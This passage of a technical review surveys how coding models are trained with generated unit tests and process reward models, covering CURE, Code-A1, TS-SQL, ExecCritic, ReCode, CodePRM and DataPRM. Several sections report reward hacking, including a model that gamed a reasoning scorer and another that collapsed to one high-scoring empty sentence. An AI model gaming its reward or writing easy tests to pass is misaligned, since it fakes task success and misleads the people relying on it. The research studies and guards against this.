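Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to write both programs and tests, using a method called CURE. The training set has 4,500 competition problems with reference tests but no reference solutions. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of reference tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all. The reward for a generated test $u$ is

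$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } u & \text{if all correct programs pass } u, \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass } u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This follows the paper's explanation rather than its printed formula, which takes a product over all programs and would therefore cancel the positive part whenever any program is wrong.

In the shop example, Test 1 gets a reward of 0 and Test 2 gets a reward of 1. If Test 2 expected 250, it would reject both correct programs and accept the double-counting one, so its reward would be −1.

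The reward comes from an analysis of when counting passed tests favours a correct program over a wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. As the number of tests grows, the correct program almost certainly wins if and only if

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0.$$

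The first term measures how often a test favours the correct program, and the second how often it favours the wrong one. For a task that the model usually misreads, $\mu$ can be negative, and adding tests then makes the wrong choice more likely. For example, if 20% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 35% of those and 70% of the wrong tests, $\mu$ is 0.13 − 0.56 = −0.43.

The table shows results on LiveCodeBench. In the last column, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the program that passes the most tests is the final answer.

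| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Correct programs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6% | 26.9% | 32.6% |
| After CURE | 57.7% | 31.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | 33.5% | 45.1% |
| After CURE | 81.4% | 40.5% | 50.5% |

Across five benchmarks, the average gains were 37.8, 5.3 and 9.0 percentage points. Part of the best-of-16 gain comes from better programs rather than better tests.

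The CURE paper also compares its reward with a simpler one that gives 1 to any test that all correct programs pass. The simpler reward would score the trivial Test 1 as highly as Test 2. With it, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. The full reward lowered these shares to 36.5% and 9.1%, but correct tests still often missed the error.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, split the two jobs between separate models. If one model sees its own program and writes the tests, it can write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them. In Code-A1, the coder earns more for passing tests, and the test writer earns more when the coder fails them. The test writer's reward is

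$$R_T = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,A.$$

$V$ is the share of tests that are valid, meaning they run, don't repeat another test and have the correct expected output. $A$ starts as the share of tests that the program fails. Once the system has stored tests that earlier programs failed, $A$ measures how much harder the new tests are than the stored ones. Rewarding validity alone led to trivial tests.

The models trained on 9,688 problems, each with a reference solution. The figures are average accuracies over three benchmarks:

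| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

The lead over human-written tests is at most about one point, so the main benefit is probably that people have to write fewer tests. In one example of a silent error, a program was supposed to list each triple of numbers that sums to zero only once. It mishandled repeated numbers but still passed the human-written tests. After training, the test writer produced lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault.

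Even so, only 36.8% of the tests written by the largest test writer were correct, up from 27.7%. During training, the system replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs, but it has no reference solution when it is used in practice.

A generated test can also be correct but too simple to catch an error. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), which also trains a coder and a test writer together, gives an example of a program that should copy one list to another but makes both names refer to the same list. A later change to one then silently changes the other. The program passed all 16 selected tests but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests. Only a test that copies a list, changes one of the two and then reads the other reveals the error.

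### Repairing SQL with generated tests

A test for a SQL query needs data as well as an expected answer, and models are bad at working out that answer in their heads. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TS-SQL*, therefore have models write a second program that computes it:

1. A model creates small artificial tables for the question.
2. Three models each write a Python program that answers the question from those tables. A vote or a fine-tuned model picks one of the programs.
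3. The SQL query and the Python program run on the same tables. If the results differ, a model sees both and revises the query.

TS-SQL uses the comparison only to guide revisions, not as a training reward. On BIRD's development set, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 58.15% to 70.93%, or to 67.60% with the simple vote. The best competing self-correction method reached 64.93%. When the models had to predict the expected answers without writing Python, accuracy fell to 29.47%.

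TS-SQL fixed 275 queries and broke 79. Xu and colleagues also applied it to queries from four other systems and reported how much of the gain came from fixing semantic errors. For CHESS, those fixes accounted for 6.9 of the 7.4 points gained, which is fairly direct evidence that generated tests can remove silent errors.

But the gain may be smaller in practice. Xu and colleagues ran the gold query on the artificial tables to check that it returned a usable result, and an analyst has no gold query. At most 71.3% of the test cases were correct. *PV-SQL* (2026), which relies on rules instead of model-written tests, reports 7.8% higher execution accuracy than TS-SQL on BIRD.

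One of the paper's examples is questionable. The question is how many male patients, on average, had lab tests each month in 1998. The original query counts each patient once per month, but the revised query counts every lab record, so a patient with three records in a month is counted three times. This is treated as a success because the gold query also counts every record, but on the most natural reading of the question, the revision introduces a silent error.

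### When code and tests share a misreading

If a model writes both the program and its test on the assumption that every payment should add the order's value, the program double-counts, the test expects 250, and the program passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two things derived from the same wrong interpretation fail on the same inputs. More tests derived from that interpretation don't help catch the error.

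*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an engineering simulation in which Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation in both its program and the expected results. The study also found a trivial test by GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tolerance was larger than the structure's expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this problem for silent errors. They collected faulty programs written by five models and excluded those that crashed. For each task, they kept the program that failed the fewest reference tests. A generated test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

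A model's tests detected 14% of a set of deliberately difficult faults when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program. Hiding the code by starting a new conversation with only the task description raised this to 25%. Asking a model that saw the code to reason step by step before writing tests didn't close the gap.

The tests executed more than 90% of the program's lines in nearly every setup, so line coverage is a weak indicator of whether they detect silent errors. This is a reason to be cautious about *CVeDRL* (2026), which rewards a test writer for coverage as well as for correct tests.

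*Coding Triangle* (2025) helps separate the effect of poor inputs from that of wrong expected outputs. When a model chose random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the model's programs scored up to 5% higher than on the reference tests. When the model wrote both inputs and outputs, its programs scored up to 40% higher. This suggests wrong expected outputs account for most of the score inflation.

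Such tests can also make an error harder to remove. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) inserted 60,780 faults into 145 code changes and had models write tests for them. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the tests required the faulty behaviour. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of those tests still passed only on the faulty code, so a developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail.

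### Checking tests against known programs

One remedy is to score tests on programs whose correctness is already known. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, do this for bug reports from open-source projects. Their test writer sees the bug report and the faulty code but no attempted repair. Its tests then run on the faulty code, the reference repair and up to eight other repairs, some correct and some wrong. Balanced accuracy, $BA$, is the average of the share of correct repairs accepted and the share of wrong repairs rejected. The reward, before a deduction for unusually long attempts, is

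$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if there is no valid submission,} \\ 0 & \text{if the faulty code passes or the reference repair fails,} \\ 0.2 & \text{otherwise, if } BA < 0.8, \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise, if } 0.8 \le BA < 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if } BA = 1. \end{cases}$$

If the double-counting program is the faulty code, Test 1 earns 0 because that program passes it. With the four programs in the first table as the other repairs, Test 2 has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and earns 0.2. Adding an unpaid order to Test 2 would raise its reward to 1.

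After imitation training and reinforcement learning, the share of tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. A second model used the tests to revise its repairs. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved:

| Source of the tests | Original repair model | Trained repair model |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
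| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained test writer lowered scores by about 4 points, even though the writer was not given the repairs. Separating test writing from repair is therefore not enough if the tests are poor. After the test writer was trained, its tests raised scores by 3 to 4 points.

### Different models for code and tests

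Another remedy is to have a different model write the tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that particular models tend to repeat the same faulty reasoning, which supports this remedy. But a different model may help mainly because it writes better tests.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied repairs to programs after software updates. The models chose test inputs, and the old program supplied the expected outputs, so a misreading could affect only the choice of inputs. The table shows what share of each model's own wrong repairs passed:

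| Repair model | Its own tests | Tests written separately by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 8.3% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4.4% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6-luna's own tests worked as well on its repairs as the tests it wrote separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence, although they compared only four models.

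In 23 tasks, the update changed a result without causing an error. Typical inputs missed 57% of all possible wrong repairs in these tasks. Adding one unusual input based on the release notes reduced this to 8%.

A separate test writer can also benefit from seeing the code. In Code-A1, hiding the code from the test writer lowered the coder's average accuracy from 56.95% to 55.00%. This seems to contradict Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that seeing the code made tests worse. The results probably differ because Code-A1 corrects expected outputs with a reference solution, so the test writer can use the code to choose inputs without carrying its errors into the tests.

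### Properties instead of expected answers

A test can also check a property that must hold for any input. In the shop example, recording a second instalment for an order must not change the total. Running the function before and after adding the instalment exposes double-counting, even if nobody knows the total should be 150.

*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that checking general rules is easier than solving the task. It reports 87.0% accuracy for verification and 63.0% for writing the program. Such rules can also help filter ordinary tests. *DeCon* (2025), which used older models, found that 62.4% of generated checks on HumanEval were wrong. Conditions that every output should satisfy detected more than 64% of these wrong checks.

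However, a model that interprets the task as counting every payment wouldn't write the instalment rule. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) also cites evidence that generated properties are often wrong or trivial, for example checking only that the output has the right type.

### Rewarding the written plan

None of these studies rewards a written test plan directly and measures whether silent errors become rarer. CURE and Code-A1 reward the runnable tests. A CURE variant for a model that reasons at length also rewards shorter reasoning, regardless of its content. ExecCritic comes closest because each submission must include a written description of the expected behaviour, but the reward depends on how the tests run.

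Some evidence weighs against trusting what a model writes about its tests. In the study of software updates, GPT-5.6-luna also had to say for each input whether the old output was still required. Using all its inputs let through 7.0% of possible wrong repairs, while using only those for which it said yes let through 15.7%, because it had often wrongly excluded the inputs that revealed the change.

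## Rewarding written reasoning, and how models exploit the reward

A reward for a written rationale usually comes from a second model that reads it. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a scorer for programming problems, then compares a model rewarded only for passing tests with one also rewarded for its reasoning.

### Teaching a scorer to recognise good reasoning

The scorer's training data starts from a collection of about 24,000 programming problems. A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, writes a rationale for a problem and then rewrites it in two directions. To improve it, the model corrects factual errors, cuts redundant steps and fills gaps in the argument. To degrade it, the model adds a flaw, such as a false statement, a misleading detour or a missing step. The instructions ask for subtle flaws that a person might plausibly make. For the shop's total, the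 three versions could look like this:

| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Improved | An order can have several payments, so I use the payments only to find the paid orders, and add each of those once. |
| Original | I find the orders that have a payment and add up their values. |
| Degraded | Each order has one payment, so I go through the payments and add the order's value each time. |

The scorer learns to rank the improved version above the original and the original above the degraded one. For a problem $x$, a better rationale $t^+$ and a worse one $t^-$, its training minimises

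$$-\log \sigma\left(s(x, t^+) - s(x, t^-)\right),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The value falls as the better rationale's lead grows.

This needs no human labels, but the procedure never compares the rewritten text with running code. A rationale counts as better because the instructions asked for a better one. If the rewriting model only expresses a wrong idea more smoothly, the scorer learns to prefer the smoother version. The scorer also reads only the problem and the rationale, so it can't tell whether the program does what the rationale describes.

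### Paying for reasoning only when the code works

Fan and colleagues combine three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{proc}}.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout, $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is the scorer's rating of the rationale, between 0 and 1. The last term is the execution gate, which counts the rating only if the program passes.

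Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem and all four fail. The table compares simply adding the rating to the reward with using the gate:

| Program | Rating of rationale | Reward, simple addition | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.37 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.37 | 1 | 0 |

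If the rewards are simply added, training makes answers like A more likely, even though A's program is as useless as the others. With the gate, all four rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training.

When all four programs pass, an outcome reward gives no training signal, but the gated reward still separates the answers by their ratings. Fan and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the model keeps learning on problems it can already solve. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in the ratings have large effects. If the four ratings are 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then discourages the last answer as strongly as it encourages the first, even though both programs are correct and their rationales received nearly the same rating.

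### More problems solved, but a similar share of hidden errors

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without the reasoning reward. The figures are percentages of problems solved. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use stricter tests than the original HumanEval and MBPP, and BigCodeBench tasks call many software libraries.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
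| HumanEval | 88.4 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 83.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| MBPP+ | 71.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| **Average** | **50.4** | **54.9** | **58.5** |

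The reasoning reward adds 3.6 points to the average. The LiveCodeBench percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved with the reasoning reward and 39 with the outcome reward, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change the lead noticeably. The HumanEval result is less certain than the table suggests. *Posterior-GRPO*, the first version of the work (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025), reported 86.6% on HumanEval and 81.1% on HumanEval+ for the model with the reasoning reward. All the other figures in the table were the same, so that model's average was 57.4%.

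ReCode also worked with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, which solved 36.1% of LiveCodeBench with the reasoning reward and 32.5% without it. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model wrote 23.4% less text with ReCode than with the outcome reward, so the gains don't come from longer rationales.

Comparing scores on the basic and stricter tests shows whether hidden errors became rarer. From MBPP to MBPP+, the score drops by 11.6 points with the outcome reward and 10.8 with ReCode, or about 44 and 41 of the 378 problems in MBPP+. On HumanEval, the drops are 4.8 and 4.9 points, or about eight of 164 problems for both models. ReCode solves more problems, but a program that passes the basic tests is about as likely to have a fault they miss as it is with the outcome reward.

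This comparison covers only faults that the basic tests miss. ReCode also reduces the number of programs that fail the basic tests, and some of those failures are surely silent errors, but Fan and colleagues don't count them separately. Not all the missed faults are silent, either. In the paper's example, the task is to check whether a number is a perfect square. The model trained on outcomes alone calls Python's `math.isqrt` without checking for negative numbers, so its program raises an error on them, which the basic tests never trigger. The ReCode model's rationale deals with negative numbers first, and its program returns `False` for them. The scorer gives this rationale 0.22 and the other model's 0.06.

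However, the ReCode program has a silent error of its own. It computes the root with `int(math.sqrt(n))`, which has limited floating-point precision, whereas `math.isqrt` is exact. For the square of 9,007,199,254,740,993, the program wrongly returns `False`. Hardly anyone will test a 32-digit number, but the example shows that a more careful rationale can come with a less exact program.

### When the gate is missing

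Fan and colleagues tested whether the gate is necessary by training the same model with two looser rewards and tracking its LiveCodeBench results for 500 steps. One reward added the rating, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed.

With simple addition, the average rating climbed to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps, while coding performance stagnated. The model had learned to write what the scorer rated highly, which is reward hacking. With the gate, the rating rose slowly and stayed moderate, and coding performance improved steadily. The difference in coding performance is better evidence for the gate than the moderate rating, because the plotted average may count failed programs as zero, in which case it can't exceed the share of programs that pass.

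The reward weighted by passed tests did better than simple addition but worse than the gate. It is especially risky for silent errors. A program that double-counts only when an order has two payments might pass nine of ten tests. With a rationale rated 0.9, it would still receive 0.81 of the process reward, almost as much as a correct program with the same rationale.

A model that earns points for each sound step can also collect more by repeating patterns that score well, as *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the paper's method for mathematics, a language model judges the steps, and a program merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one unit with one reward, so ten sound steps in a row earn no more than one.

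### What the gate leaves out

The gate is only as reliable as the tests. Suppose that every order in the tests has a single payment, and that two of four programs pass. One is correct and has a plain rationale rated 0.5, while the other double-counts when an order has several payments but has a confident rationale rated 0.9. With an outcome reward, both have an advantage of +1. With the gate, the correct program gets +0.75 and the double-counting one +1.22. The reasoning reward therefore reinforces the silent error more than the correct program, and the gate doesn't prevent this because both programs pass the tests.

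The gate also gives no credit for the reasoning in failed programs, even when that reasoning is sound and the program fails because of a missing import. This removes a main advantage of process rewards, providing a training signal on problems the model can't yet solve.

He and colleagues use failed solutions more selectively. A reasoning model first writes a long exploratory text and then a short answer. When the answer is wrong, their method finds the exploratory steps that reappear in it and penalises only those, since some of the ideas the model abandoned may have been right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 6.67 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, equivalent to two of its 30 problems. But the penalty is proportional to the answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, which is zero when all the answers fail, so this method doesn't help with the hardest problems either.

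Process rewards may not help at all when used less selectively. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested rewards based on ratings by a language model, rules that check intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty, with several ways of splitting the reasoning into steps. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Even a plausible signal tended to suit only one kind of task, such as linear algebra but not logic.

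Fan and colleagues also tested the gate alongside a graded outcome reward, which gives +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for a wrong result, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. After 400 training steps, the model solved 24.1% of LiveCodeBench with the graded reward alone, 25.3% with ReCode alone and 27.1% with both. The two rewards seem to complement each other, but the graded one penalizes silent errors less than loud ones, the same drawback as the middle level of Yao and colleagues' reward.

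### How often the scorer is right

To test the scorer, Fan and colleagues built a benchmark called LCB-RB. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote 50 solutions for each of many LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then checked whether each rationale was sound and whether the program followed it. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining cases by hand. The benchmark has 219 pairs, each with a sound and a flawed rationale for the same problem. Fan and colleagues kept only solutions whose programs follow their rationales.

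| Scorer | Better rationale chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 53.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 61.6% |
| ReCode's 7B scorer | 62.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% |

The ReCode scorer picks the better rationale in about 137 of 219 pairs, compared with 110 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the scorer is better than chance but not clearly different from the next three models in the table. It chose correctly in 88.6% of the code pairs on RewardBench, an older benchmark that compares finished solutions, so judging a rationale is apparently much harder than judging the code.

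Even 62.6% may be an overestimate, because the same Qwen model wrote the scorer's training examples and the rationales in LCB-RB. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote half of the training examples instead, accuracy on LCB-RB fell to 55.3%. Fan and colleagues think the weaker generator and the mixture of styles made the training data noisier. Their explanation is plausible because accuracy on RewardBench fell too, but the drop on LCB-RB would also be expected if the scorer had partly learned the Qwen model's writing patterns.

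Even such a weak scorer can improve a model, perhaps because its errors partly average out over many training examples. The gate also helps by restricting the ratings to programs that pass. But some of the gain may come from having a training signal when every answer in a group is correct, whatever the quality of the ratings. Replacing the scorer with Skywork's produced worse results in the first 500 steps, so the ratings do seem to matter. However, the two scorers are almost equally accurate on LCB-RB, so the benchmark doesn't explain the difference. A run with random ratings and the same gate would show how much the content of the ratings contributes.

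Accuracy on fixed pairs is also weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that, for PRMs in general, standard tests measure how well a scorer ranks solutions or finds errors, but not what happens when a model writes text specifically to raise the score.

There is a more basic doubt about how much the quality of a rationale reveals about the code. Fan and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the reasoning behind 33,146 programs, after excluding programs that didn't follow their rationales:

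| Reasoning | Programs | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 11,509 | 27.2% |
| Flawed | 21,637 | 23.3% |

They call this a strong statistical dependence because a difference this large would almost never arise by chance in such a big sample. But the difference is only four percentage points, and 62% of the programs that passed had reasoning the judge considered flawed. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 91 of 100 sampled cases, though it may be too strict about minor flaws, since the researchers found relatively few clear flaws when they assembled LCB-RB. Either way, these figures suggest better reasoning alone would raise the share of correct programs only modestly.

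### Letting the scorer see the program

*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a scorer shouldn't judge the reasoning without the code. A step in a programming rationale may only name an algorithm or describe a data structure, which is hard to fault before the program exists, whereas a step in a mathematical solution often contains a partial result that a reader can check. The paper's PRM therefore scores each reasoning step after reading the problem, all the reasoning steps, the finished program and the results of running it on public tests, including any error details.

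The labels come from a tree search over 600 programming problems from APPS. The search explores different chains of reasoning and generates programs from them. A reasoning step's label is the average share of hidden tests that the resulting programs pass. If a step leads to two programs that pass 100% and 80% of the tests, its label is 0.9.

Li and colleagues prefer graded labels to right-or-wrong ones, because a reasoning step may be a good idea even if all the programs based on it narrowly fail. But those programs may contain silent errors that appear only on unusual inputs, and the reasoning behind them still gets a nearly perfect label. In their experiments, graded labels raised the average share of tests passed, but the share of problems fully solved stayed about the same.

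They tested the PRM by letting it choose among up to 16 solutions from GPT-4o-mini. Each column covers 100 APPS problems:

| Scorer | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B, for mathematics | 37% | 37% | 21% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, for mathematics and code | 38% | 35% | 17% |
| CodePRM-7B | 54% | 52% | 23% |

A PRM that Li and colleagues trained in the usual way, without the program and test results, did no better than a random scorer. It also used right-or-wrong labels, so the comparison changes two things at once. But untrained models also did better when given the program and its test results, which suggests that this information matters most. Part of the benefit may be trivial, because a scorer given the public test results can reject failing programs without judging any reasoning. A fair comparison would include a rule that does only this.

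CodePRM also guides repairs. When a program fails a public test, the PRM flags the reasoning steps with low scores, and the model rewrites them. Combined with a tree search, this method solved 62%, 57% and 29% of the problems at the three levels, compared with 59%, 49% and 28% for the best rival method. A program that passes all the public tests skips the repair stage, so any silent errors in it remain. Li and colleagues used the PRM only to choose and repair answers, not to train the model that writes them, so their results don't show whether a model could learn to exploit it.

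*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines execution results with the model's own critique of its work. It avoids using a specially trained reward model because such models need expensive training data and may reward the wrong things.

### Scorers trained on mathematics

An experiment presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 seems to contradict CodePRM. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one PRM on mathematical solutions and another on programming solutions. Both read only the problem and the solution steps, without test results. Each then chose among several answers from three different models. The figures are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench:

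| Model that writes the code | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematical PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematical PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons and tied in two. This conflicts with CodePRM, probably partly because these PRMs are larger. They have 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as those of Li and colleagues, so they may recognise more errors by reading alone. Better training data probably helped too, since Chen and colleagues kept only solutions in which several language models agreed on where the error was when they trained the mathematical PRM. The result shows that a large mathematical PRM can help to select code, but it doesn't show that training on code is pointless.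 The benefit also doesn't extend to every task that involves code, since mathematical PRMs do poorly on data analysis.

It's unclear what the mathematical PRM responds to in a program. Chen and colleagues compared the internal patterns that different answers produce in a language model. The patterns from the mathematical and programming answers that the PRMs selected were more similar to each other (30.95) than those from unselected answers (26.75). In one example, answers in which the model reconsiders its earlier steps scored higher. Reconsidering can be a sign of careful reasoning, but a model can also imitate it without correcting anything.

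### Why a fluent mistake can score well

Direct tests of PRMs in mathematics show that they often miss faulty steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, examined how well several scorers recognise correct and incorrect steps:

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
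| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Researchers trace the scorer's leniency partly to its training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A wrong solution usually contains many good steps before its first error, so the scorer is trained on far more good steps than bad ones and learns to approve any step that looks plausible.

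Accepting wrong answers does more lasting damage than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, and best-of-N selection picks at random among the accepted answers. If a share $p$ of the model's answers is correct, then with many samples the chance of picking a correct one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, the limit is 59%, however many answers the model writes. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it's 77%. If the scorer rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the limit is 100%, and the model only has to write more answers to reach it. A scorer that does accept some wrong answers is likely to accept code with silent errors, because nothing about it looks broken.

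Agrawal and colleagues reduced the leniency by training the PRM on pairs of steps with the same beginning, one right and one wrong. For harder examples, they took a step from later in the same solution and presented it too early, so that it looked relevant but didn't yet follow. This lowered the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

Another weakness is that some reward models' scores depend little on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores, whereas changing numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them a lot. They conclude that these models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent. The rationale for the shop's faulty query is coherent, so it would score well by that standard.

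Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured similar effects in two mathematical PRMs with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in a score that ranges from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Replacing the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
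| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first two rows are reassuring, since ordinary changes of wording hardly matter. The last row is less reassuring, because the Skywork PRM takes off only 0.15 for an unfounded assumption that is written out in the solution, and the assumption behind a double-counted total often isn't written out at all.

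Training against these scores exposed larger problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's score as the reward and giving no reward for correct answers. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence scored highly because it contains no errors, and this PRM checks for errors rather than progress.

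For the Skywork run, they also measured how much of the gain depended on style. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When another model rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Rephrasing had only a small effect in the table, but those solutions came from models that had not been trained against the PRM. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much better reasoning either, because almost all the answers were still wrong.

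This test is extreme because the model was too small to solve most of the problems, so it had little chance of earning a high score by solving them, and nothing in the reward checked its answers. An execution gate would have given the empty sentence no process reward, because it came without a working program. The gate wouldn't block wording that raises the rating of an answer whose program passes its tests, and among those answers only the rating determines which ones training favours.

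## Step checkers that run code against the data

CodePRM scores reasoning better when it is also given test results, but a question about a company's data usually comes without tests. A checker can still run its own code on the data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for data-analysis agents, which are models that write code, run it and use the output to choose their next step.

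### A map with a missing zone

In one of their examples, an agent had to draw a map of proposed roads and deforestation. It planned to show a 5.5 km risk zone in light pink, but the map it saved had no such zone. A PRM rated the step correct because the plan was sensible, the plotting code ran without failing and the output indicated a successful save. The error was visible only in the image, which the PRM didn't check.

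The shop's double-counted total is similar, because the query looks fine until someone counts the joined rows. A checker with access to the two tables can count those rows. The PRM in Reward-SQL reads the rows that each subquery returns, but it can't run further checks.

PRMs that read code without running it can miss silent errors, and they can also give low scores to visible errors that the agent goes on to fix. For example, an agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. Qiu and colleagues collected steps like this from attempts that ended in a correct answer, and found that existing PRMs often scored them low.

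### How DataPRM scores a step

The new checker, DataPRM, is a small model with 4 billion parameters. It goes through the agent's work one step at a time:

1. It reads the task, the earlier steps, its own earlier verdicts and the new step, which consists of the agent's reasoning, code and output.
2. It writes a check, such as recomputing a total, and runs it on the agent's files. For a manual or an image, it can send a question to another model.
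3. It reads the result and decides whether to run another check.
4. It gives the step a score and a short explanation.

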